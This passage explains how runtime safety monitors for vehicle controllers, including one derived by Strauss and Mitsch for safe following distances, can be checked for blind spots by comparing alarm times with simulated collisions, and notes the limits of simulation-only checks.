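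The monitor that Yu and colleagues use to repair learned controllers has a similar limit. It must use two successive observations to estimate how fast a safety certificate is changing, and the possible error grows in proportion to the time between the observations.

### Collisions without an alarm

Testers can look for a monitor's blind spots by comparing its alarms with a separate record of collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) applies this idea to rules for keeping a safe distance between two cars. Strauss and Mitsch proved that cars obeying the rules never collide in a mathematical model of their motion. From the same model they derived a monitor that raises an alarm when a simulated car does something the model does not allow. The simulation tracks the cars' positions whether or not there is an alarm, so a run can have both an alarm and a collision, only an alarm,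 only a collision, or neither.

| | Collision | No collision |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm beforehand | The car broke the rules and the monitor noticed | The car broke the rules without harm |
| No alarm | The model behind the monitor is wrong | Normal driving |

In one test, the rear car had a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one step too long. The monitor raised an alarm before the collision, and braking as prescribed at that moment would have prevented it. If a collision happens with no earlier alarm, the fault is in the model. Strauss and Mitsch propose searching for such cases when nobody has yet proved the model safe, and then studying the sequence of actions that led to the crash. They do not report how many such cases this search finds, and the controllers in their examples are not learned.

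The comparison should work just as well with a learned controller, because it needs only the times of alarms and collisions. If a developer reports 50 collisions in simulation, 40 of them after an alarm, those 40 may be due to a slow fallback or a late warning, while the other ten show which hazards the monitor cannot detect.

However, both records come from the same simulator, so comparing them cannot reveal an error such as exaggerated tyre grip. Strauss and Mitsch left tyre friction out of their mathematical model because including it would have made the proof much harder. A developer would need braking tests with a real car to check that simplification.
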